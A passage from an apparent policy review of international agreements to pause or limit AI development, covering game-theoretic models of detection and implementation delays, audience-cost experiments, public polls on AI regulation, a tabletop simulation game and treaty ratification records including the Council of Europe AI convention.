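Gan chose most of these inputs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, which is close to the assumed lag, but nobody has measured the catch-up time. The relationship between delay and the length of an agreement is more credible than any particular month the model gives.

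The result is sensitive to how similar the two countries are. If the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41 per cent of its progress from diffusion, its catch-up time starts at 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts 2.5 months even with an instant response. An implementation delay of more than about three weeks would rule out the agreement. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring.

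A lead therefore has opposite effects in different models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it can make the laggard unwilling to pause, while in Gan's it gives the leader time to respond to a violation. However, Gan assumes that both countries would have equal control in an open race, which overstates the follower's prospects. If the leader expects 55 per cent of control, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

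Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts when the pause expires and still finishes first. The leader's response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack. The model also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

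The threat to respond is credible only if restarting is also better than waiting. With Gan's payoffs, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. A government would rather wait if political opposition reduced its payoff from restarting by more than 0.4, perhaps because voters had come to support the pause. Its rival could then cheat safely, however good the inspections were.

High risk can have the same effect. When Gan replaces the assumed chances of catastrophe with the higher ones from the simulation, the leader at first considers a race too dangerous to restart, so a cheater would have nothing to fear. Safety research during the pause makes the threat to restart the race believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4.

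Cooperation lasts longer if the countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research. This lowers the risk they face while they comply, so each has more to lose from a collapse. Gan finds that the agreement could then last until month 25.5. It could also start with an implementation delay of up to about 6.6 months, rather than 5.1.

The model leaves out false alarms and includes monitoring only as an expense, although inspections may also reveal military secrets. It treats each review of the agreement separately, so the countries cannot build trust by renewing it. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every stage, so two countries that could keep an agreement may still fail to make one.

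### Capabilities that stay hidden until deployment

Detection takes longer when a developer can keep its best AI model to itself. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this in a model of two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Neither firm is in danger until the capability of at least one gets ahead of safety. From then on, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a hazard rate λ, assumed constant here. A firm's progress at top speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

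In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at top speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that start level with safety advance only as fast as safety does. Which of these is possible depends on the hazard:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so joint restraint is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least that high. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, so it will do this only if the hazard is higher still. Suppose α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. The firms will not pace together if the hazard is below 0.05 a year, and they will not both race for ever if it is above 0.10. Between those values they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

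Now suppose that a firm's rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of *L*. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival notices. The rival then races too, but it cannot develop faster than the cheater, so the lead is permanent. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 0.30, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which the firms can still pace:

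| Hazard rate per year | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | no lag is short enough |
| 0.06 | 10.5 months |
| 0.07 | 2.0 years |
| 0.08 | 3.5 years |
| 0.09 | 6.1 years |
| 0.10 or more | any lag |

The firms can tolerate longer lags when they fear a disaster more, because a secret lead is then worth less to the firm that builds it. In Gan's model, by contrast, high risk can make an agreement unworkable. Sole control is such a large prize that a country may still cheat when the danger is high, and its frightened rival may not respond.

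The lags in the table are probably too generous for AI. The model assumes that a hidden system brings no profit and creates no risk until its owner deploys it. But a developer can use an internal model to speed up its next round of research, which would make a secret lead more valuable. A government programme might never deploy its best system publicly, so the wait for deployment could be indefinite.

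Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. For an agreement between governments, this would mean giving foreign or international inspectors access to unreleased models, which is a much greater demand than letting them count chips.

### Waiting for the other side to stop first

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harder choice, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay and keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger.

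Suppose profits and risk follow the same simple pattern as before, but with no safety progress and a hazard λ greater than α. Each firm would then gladly stop if the other did. Comparing the value of stopping first with that of racing for ever shows that endless racing is an equilibrium when the average delay is at least

(λ + β − α)/(*r*α)

where *r* is the discount rate. If α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1, λ is 0.3 and *r* is 0.30, the limit is 3.3 years. If *r* is 0.80, it is 1.25 years. Beyond the limit, two firms that both want to stop may carry on until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice soon enough if it stops.

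Faster detection removes this outcome, but it also means that a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each would like to stop second. Both therefore develop the technology further than they would with instant detection. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions on the payoffs, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

Doubts about the rival make this worse. Fudenberg and Koh add some chance that the other firm will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster detection may at first make stopping harder because it encourages each firm to wait for the other. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

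Domestic politics could cause this doubt. A president may want to halt development but lack the votes or the legal power to make companies comply. That country would look to a foreign government much like one that never intended to stop. Inspectors could report that the data centres were still running, but not whether the president would eventually win the vote.

### Which delays and domestic actors the models include

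| Model | Players | Delay | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | AI teams | none | none |
| Emery-Xu, Park and Trager | countries | none | none |
| Roussel and colleagues | two states | none | named as a limitation |
| Abraham and colleagues | two countries | one round before punishment | companies follow the national choice |
| Gan | leader and follower | random detection delay, fixed implementation delay | none in the agreement game |
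| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | two firms | fixed delay until deployment | no governments |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | two firms | random detection delay | no governments |

None of these models includes message delay or the time needed for domestic approval. Gan's model starts counting time when both countries pause, so the months spent on talks and votes have to be accounted for separately. Detection delay gets the most attention, perhaps because it fits easily into a two-player game. Modeling a slow vote requires a third player who can delay or reject what a government has agreed to.

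None of these models includes both a government and companies that might resist it. Fudenberg and Koh explain when firms would restrain themselves for profit, while Gan and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can already control their firms. A government that had to pass a law or win a court case before its companies would stop could appear to be cheating in the meantime. Its rival might then restart development in response to a delay that nobody intended.

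Domestic politics would be easiest to add to Gan's model through the implementation delay, since responding to a violation may require a budget, a change in the law or the cooperation of companies that have moved their chips to other work. A legislature could authorise a specific response when it approves the treaty, so the government would not need a second vote after a violation. This would shorten the delay and make the threat to restart more believable. It might also make the treaty harder to pass, because legislators would have to approve a future race along with the pause.

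## Experiments, surveys and simulation games

A leader can also try to make a threat to restart AI development more believable by announcing it in public, because voters may punish a leader who backs down. The support a leader loses at home this way is called an audience cost. Fearon argued in a 1994 article that these costs let a government show resolve in a crisis by making a public threat, since a leader who did not mean it would avoid the risk. They can also commit a leader who would otherwise have given in. Democracies should benefit most, because their voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

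A public threat to restart could help where voters have come to like an AI pause, since in Gan's model their opposition to restarting can make a government prefer to wait. Suppose this opposition lowers the value of restarting to 0.4, while waiting is worth 0.6. A leader who would lose more than 0.2 by breaking a public promise to restart would still do better to restart.

### Whether voters punish empty threats

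Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid bluffing. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing the same imaginary crisis to randomly chosen groups. One group reads that the president stayed out, and another that the president threatened to use force and then backed down. The difference in approval between the two groups is the audience cost.

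In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used experiments to provide the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. These costs appeared under a wide range of conditions and were larger when the president escalated further before backing down. They were largest among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that some people disapprove of a leader for breaking a promise, and others for threatening force at all. Suppose approval is 12 points lower for a president who threatened force and backed down than for one who stayed out, and that the threat alone would have lowered it by 5 points. Only the other 7 points are then a penalty for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger's experiment separated the two penalties, and suggested that earlier experiments may overestimate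 how much people care about inconsistency. The results also varied considerably with the leader's constituency. A president whose supporters dislike confrontation could lose more support by threatening to restart an AI race than by failing to carry out the threat.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, which let them say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that they would respond later by other means. Governments in an AI agreement would have plenty of similar excuses. For example, a government that had promised to restart after a "serious" violation could decide that the training run it had discovered was not serious.

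The public also cared more about whether a policy was right than about whether it matched the leader's words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public, one opposed to confrontation, punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Tomz had argued that audience costs should be larger when the public has reasons to be dovish. If Snyder and Borghard are right, audience costs would not make the threat in the example above credible. The threat is weak because voters like the pause, and those voters are the least likely to punish a leader for continuing it.

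History is imperfect evidence, since leaders who feared the penalty would have avoided it. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders avoid bluffs mainly because bluffing is bad policy. They also found that authoritarian governments did not understand democratic threats as the theory requires. China's leaders might therefore find an American president's public promise no more believable than a private one.

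### Promises of restraint

Most of this research is about threats to fight, whereas a government that joins an AI pause promises not to do something. Levy and colleagues reported in 2015 that voters also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated their experiment in July and August 2021. It again found a penalty for empty threats, but people supported a leader who broke a promise to stay out at least as much as one who behaved consistently.

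Going to war is very different from restarting a training programme, so the result may not apply to AI. If it does, a president who publicly promised to pause AI development would lose little domestic support by resuming it, and a rival would learn little from the promise.

A leader can also promise voters to refuse a strict limit. In the earlier bargain over a limit between 0 and 100, B offers 60, the most that A's government will accept if no legislature has to approve. Suppose A's leader now promises in public never to go above 20. The table measures the audience cost of breaking that promise in the same points as distance from the government's ideal of 30:

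| Audience cost | B's offer | Distance from A's government's ideal | Total loss to A's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| more than 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

An audience cost of 15 weakens the limit without helping A's government, which gets terms closer to what it wants but loses as much in support at home as it gains from them. The promise helps A's government only when the audience cost exceeds 30, because the government would then rather have no deal than break its word. This resembles the Schelling conjecture, with voters in place of a legislature. If real audience costs are as small as Snyder and Borghard think, such promises would mostly produce weaker AI limits and do little for the leaders who make them.

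### What people want from an AI agreement

Other experiments test which kinds of agreement people would support. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The global agreements they proposed differed in subject, enforcement, number of member countries (from 40 to 160), and which countries or organisation led the drafting. Respondents cared most about broad participation. They preferred the United Nations to lead and strongly supported some forms of enforcement.

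Respondents worried most often about weapons and job losses, but agreements about personal data won more support. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect governments to be more effective at protecting data. A treaty on the uses of AI that people fear most may therefore not win the most public support.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

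Respondents chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 per cent of the time. When the aims differed, respondents must have picked safety in about 60 per cent of cases. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, respondents picked international rules in roughly 53 per cent of cases when the two proposals differed on this point.

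Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI limit, were the least keen on international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international ones. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was too weak to be statistically significant. Across all seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices most obviously affect others.

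Neither experiment varied whether a particular rival would take part, which is the most important comparison for a model of two states. The number of members is a poor substitute, since an agreement among 160 countries could still leave out China. A simple test would be to tell half of an American sample that China had ratified a limit and the other half that it had refused, then ask both groups whether the Senate should approve the limit.

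Even then, people might doubt that the rival would comply. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. However, those who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in many actors, including rivals.

Messages about an AI arms race may not change many minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American experiment in which most such messages had little effect. But among people who read one of the messages, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 per cent, and they were also more likely to see such investment as incompatible with cooperation.

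### Polls on pausing and regulating AI

Ordinary polls find majorities for restricting advanced AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A separate Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the institute's more recent result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in the United States.

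| Source | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | a six-month pause on AI development (2023) | about 60% |
| Roussel and colleagues | no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | national-security testing of the most capable models | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | federal oversight, in the most popular of eight framings | 78% |
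| AI Policy Institute | a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% |

An off switch is easy to support because it has no obvious drawback. Other polls ask whether people would accept a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar preference in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to act more responsibly. Sponsors with a stake in the result may choose wording that favours it.

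RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly fits the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that Americans rated US dominance as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably, but the same respondents preferred to have AI governed by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships. A president could probably find public support for either a race or an agreement, depending on how the choice was presented.

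Many Americans also think China is ahead in AI, contrary to the models. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 41 per cent of women thought China was more advanced, while 7 per cent thought the United States was. Among men, the figures were 31 and 18 per cent. In Gan's model, the United States has a six-month lead, and a pause uses it up. A voter who thinks China is ahead may instead see a pause as a chance to catch up, or as something that would lock in China's lead.

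Chinese opinion is harder to interpret. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. They still strongly supported regulation, and leaned towards thinking that AI could not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. About 26 per cent thought AI would be safe regardless of how much the two countries cooperated.

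Students are not typical of the population, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that China's public debate on AI is quiet because the state controls it, not because people consent. An American negotiator should therefore not take the lack of visible opposition as proof that a Chinese commitment has wide support.

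### From support to votes

A party can lose votes by backing a popular policy. Suppose 64 per cent of voters favour an AI limit and 36 per cent oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 5 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a party that backs the limit gains 1.3 per cent of the electorate and loses 1.8 per cent. Polls that measure only agreement miss this difference in intensity. It is also hard to infer from the results of the 2026 midterms, because industry spending and many other issues affected the same races.

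Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest who might care enough to change their vote. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. Left-right ideology made no difference, so an AI limit need not divide voters along party lines. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where major events can change opinion sharply. An accident might therefore increase both how many people want a limit and how much they care.

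Polls may not reflect the preferences of the people who approve treaties. In the same experiment, respondents with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Legislators and senior officials are probably more like these respondents than like the average voter.

### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

Simulation games let people act out a whole negotiation, including the mistakes and misunderstandings that survey questions leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about a race to build transformative AI. The sessions took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

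Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players, including students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In at least ten sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk already. Twenty-one sessions were in Britain and seven in the United States, and none of the in-person sessions were in China.

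In the basic version, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

Players usually reached agreements only after a government had imposed cooperation. The Chinese team could more easily nationalise its companies, while the American team more often formed partnerships with its own. Even after agreeing to slow down, players found it hard to trust each other and often cheated. Stealing a rival's model or algorithms was among the most common events. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

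Domestic politics also mattered in these sessions. Government policy was slow and mostly reacted to events. American elections disrupted long-term plans, while the Chinese team was generally more consistent in its efforts to reduce risk. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each side's political autonomy. A limit that one government saw as a step towards its own overthrow would be difficult to sustain, even if inspectors could check it well.

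The rules produce some of these results. A government that gets only two policy actions a turn will struggle to keep up with the technology, and secret, simultaneous moves make cheating easy. The effect of elections may partly come from how players act their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. No team plays a legislature, so the sessions provide little evidence about how a vote on a treaty would go.

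The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the study with a fourth colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so much of the rest relied on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. The sessions are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but they cannot show how often each would happen.

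### Putting the results into a model

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates audience costs for 125 countries from their behaviour in past disputes. It uses a repeated game in which countries can start a dispute, stand firm, escalate or back down. Each country has its own audience cost, and the estimates are the values that make the model's predictions best fit the historical record. However, the estimates come from military crises, and governments have not yet made and broken enough AI agreements for anyone to estimate audience costs from them in the same way.

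Survey experiments could supply other inputs. In the worked example of Battaglini and Harstad's model, a party's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points for each point the median voter would save under that party. That figure was invented, but researchers could estimate something like it by describing two candidates who differ on an AI limit and asking people how they would vote. They could also test how much an accident, or a rival's decision to ratify, changes the strictest limit people would accept.

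A model should treat such estimates as wide ranges. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for oversight varied by 19 points across the eight framings, more than four times the sampling error of 4.2 points. Uncertainty on that scale matters because it can change how ambitious a treaty negotiators propose, as Köke and Lange showed.

None of these surveys measures delay. Respondents can say whether they would approve a treaty, but not how many months a committee would hold it up or how soon a ministry would answer a warning. A simulation game could come closer to measuring delay if one team played a legislature that could stall or reject a treaty while the other teams kept building AI. Its designers would still need records of real negotiations to decide how much time each turn represents.

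## Ratification of past treaties and of the first AI treaty

The signing and ratification dates of thousands of past treaties show how long approval at home tends to take. The largest study, *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2013), covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. The texts are much alike, so differences in ratification speed mostly come from the countries that sign them.

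### Half within two years

About half of the treaties entered into force within two years of signature. A total of 2,030 had entered into force by 2007, more than nine in ten of them within five years. Of the 565 treaties not in force, about 60 per cent were more than five years old, and one between France and Chad dated from 1960.

These figures do not fit a constant hazard rate very well. A rate that brought half of the treaties into force within two years would leave 18 per cent still not in force after five years and only 3 per cent after ten. Countries also differed widely, and a model that gave Japan and Brazil the same chance of ratifying each year would be wrong about both. All 15 of Japan's investment treaties were in force, while Brazil had signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none.

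Haftel and Thompson used survival analysis, which compares treaties that have waited equally long and estimates how each feature of the two countries changes the hazard rate of entry into force. A treaty still unratified when the data end counts as having waited at least until then. They scored each country's approval rules from 0 (no legislative vote) through 1 (a majority in one chamber) and 2 (a majority in both) to 3 (a supermajority). Each pair of countries received the higher of its two scores, because they assumed that the country with the harder approval process determines how long ratification takes. Every treaty with the United States therefore scores 3.

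The model predicted that almost all treaties would be in force within five years when neither country needed a legislative vote, but only about half when one country needed a majority in two chambers. Raising the score one standard deviation above the average, a fairly typical difference between pairs of countries, lowered the rate at which pending treaties entered into force (the hazard rate) by more than 25 per cent. If that rate were constant over time, a 25 per cent reduction would lengthen a median wait of two years to two years and eight months.

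Democracies ratified slightly faster than other states in most versions of the analysis. Haftel and Thompson suggest that this is because foreign governments can see the obstacles in an open political system before they sign. Obstacles in a less open system can be harder to foresee, as with the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 1992. The US Senate, which needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, did so quickly, but almost twenty years later the Russian parliament still had not. An American official complained of "unspecified concerns" in Russia that nobody could have anticipated. With an AI agreement, too, the country without a two-thirds rule could be the slower one to ratify.

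Allies also ratified sooner, and so did countries that voted alike in the United Nations General Assembly. The United States and China would have neither advantage.

### Treaties that wait for time in the Senate

The United States takes even longer to ratify multilateral treaties. In *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, Kelley and Pevehouse examined those that had needed the Senate's consent since 1967. On average, presidents took about two years to send a signed treaty to the Senate, and ratification took another two. A quarter of the treaties were never ratified. But the process can be quick with enough support. In March 2003 the United States signed the protocols that admitted several new members to NATO, and the Senate gave its consent in May.

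Kelley and Pevehouse argue that a group much smaller than the 34 senators needed to defeat a treaty in a vote can still block it, which a simple model that counts opponents would miss. The Senate has little time for debate, and a few determined opponents can threaten to use up so much of it that supporters prefer to work on something else. President Clinton sent the United Nations convention on the law of the sea to the Senate in 1994. More than two-thirds of senators have sometimes supported it, but the Senate has never consented to it. As a senator, Barack Obama urged President Bush to submit a treaty on tobacco control, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it either.

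Kelley and Pevehouse also found that presidents were less likely to send treaties to the Senate when they had more support in Congress. They argue that a president with a friendly Congress could use the time a treaty takes to pass domestic laws instead. An AI treaty could therefore lie inside the American win-set and still wait years to be sent to the Senate. A popular president at the start of a first term may be especially reluctant to spend time on a treaty, even though such a president might seem the ideal partner for a foreign government.

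A long wait for ratification also makes it more likely that the leader who signed the treaty will have left office. At the illustrative hazard of 0.25 a year used for the delay bound, the chance that the leader has left is 39 per cent after two years and 63 per cent after four. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, under President Obama. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would not ratify it and was withdrawing its signature.

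### Whether strict treaties take longer

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, studied 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. For each treaty, they recorded year by year whether each country that could ratify it did so. Requiring a simple majority in the legislature had no significant effect. Requiring a supermajority lowered the odds of ratification in a given year by about 32 per cent, compared with countries that needed no legislative vote. The United States alone did not account for this effect.

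Spilker and Koubi called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, provisions for monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had 24 per cent lower odds of ratification than soft ones. Ratification in a given year was more than twice as likely for a soft treaty in a country that needed only a simple majority as for a hard treaty in a country that needed a supermajority.

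In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 agreements to study why some signatories never ratify arms control treaties. The share that had signed but not ratified was 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Neither the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty nor its procedures for compliance and disputes explained the gap between signing and ratifying. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

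The study came out of a two-day research event. Counting verification mechanisms is a crude way to measure how intrusive they are, and some of the participation figures are out of date. More recent United Nations records show that 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories, or 17 per cent, have yet to ratify.

The two results may still be compatible, because Spilker and Koubi included countries that never signed, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked only at those that did. Strict terms could discourage governments from signing without slowing ratification by those that do. Spilker and Koubi also expect strict terms to matter less where countries can punish violations in kind, which is hard with pollution but easier with weapons. A mutual limit on AI training would be closer to arms control in this respect, so inspections may delay it less than the environmental record suggests.

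Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains the gap, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases and did not test it with their data. External threats may matter too. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, argues that an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. After 13 years, only 110 of 197 eligible states had joined the convention banning cluster munitions, and many of the states that stay out of such treaties own the weapons they cover. Fear of a rival's AI programme might make a government want a treaty limiting AI but also hesitate to ratify it.

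### The treaties that nobody signed

All these figures make ratification look easier than it would be for a treaty chosen at random. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they open talks on an investment treaty only when they think the treaty is very likely to succeed. The United States and China negotiated one for years without signing it, so the estimates include no treaty between the two countries that matter most for AI.

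Selection can also hide much of the effect of approval rules. Suppose two countries could each sign the same 100 treaties. One has an easy approval process, signs all of them and ratifies 90. The other could get only 40 through its legislature. It signs the 50 that seem most likely to pass and ratifies 38 of those. A researcher who sees only signed treaties would find ratification rates of 90 and 76 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points. But the strict rules prevented 52 ratifications, mostly of treaties that the second country never signed.

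Haftel and Thompson are less worried about selection because they want to explain what happens after signature. They also modelled signature and ratification together and got much the same results. That is reassuring for their own question, but negotiators can't infer from it how long an AI treaty would take to ratify if governments signed it during a crisis, before checking whether their legislatures would accept it.

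Governments can also avoid a difficult vote by choosing another kind of agreement. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, negotiators made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political agreement so that it would not need a vote in the Senate. Such deals do not appear in ratification statistics, although they are often the ones whose approval was most in doubt.

The statistics also leave out the time spent preparing treaties. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. Officials had prepared most of the treaties for years or decades, working out definitions and ways to check compliance while they waited for a political opening.

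### Seven years of work on an AI treaty

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It requires governments to make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by letting people challenge decisions an AI system makes about them. It does not limit how powerful a system can be.

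European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the preparatory work to 2019, when a committee began to examine whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text in about two years. ChatGPT was released during the first year of negotiations. The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

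The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted it to bind only public bodies, with an option for states to extend it to companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies from the start. Under the compromise, the full rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts", and it declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will do this by applying the treaty's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures".

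By October 2026, only three signatories had declared whether they will apply the rules to companies. Norway and the EU will, and Ukraine will take other measures instead. The other 18 can wait until they ratify to declare, so their partners do not yet know what they are committing to do about companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Negotiators also left out most of what an AI arms agreement would cover. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore ratify the convention and still train a military model of any size.

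These concessions fit a pattern Kelley and Pevehouse describe, in which American negotiators get most of what they ask for and the United States still does not ratify. They point out that if this happens repeatedly, a reluctant Senate may stop winning concessions because other governments no longer expect the United States to join. They cite research which found that the United States weakened its position in later talks on climate and biosafety by failing to ratify the biodiversity convention. A government asked to weaken an AI treaty for the Senate's sake could reasonably demand some evidence that the Senate would then approve it.

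### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Eunews reported that the organisation's secretary general expressed hope at the signing ceremony that ratifications would follow quickly.

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on the first day. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, 21 had signed by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The most recent change the database records is Albania's signature in June.

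The convention is almost certainly not in force. For it to be in force at the start of December 2026, the fifth ratification would have had to come by the end of August. The Dutch list has usually recorded changes within about a month, and in late October it still showed only one ratification. Some websites say otherwise. Werner (2024) announced, in an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* dated August 2025, that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by Britain, France and Norway, among others. None of the three had ratified it, and France had not signed it.

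This is slow even compared with other treaties. If each signatory had a 50% chance of ratifying within two years, at a constant rate, about nine of the 21 would have ratified by 23 October 2026. That benchmark is lenient, because the two-year figure for investment treaties measures the time until both countries have ratified, and one country alone would usually take less.

The convention has no numerical targets, inspectors or penalties, and relies on reports and discussion among its members, so strict terms can't easily explain the delay. Haftel and Thompson suggest that treaties with many members can stall because a leader gets credit for signing, and no single state gets blamed for keeping the treaty out of force while several others are also holding back. This may affect the convention more than most treaties, since a country that ratifies early has to write reports and gets little in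 return.

### What the EU can promise by itself

The EU took just over 20 months to ratify the AI treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău.

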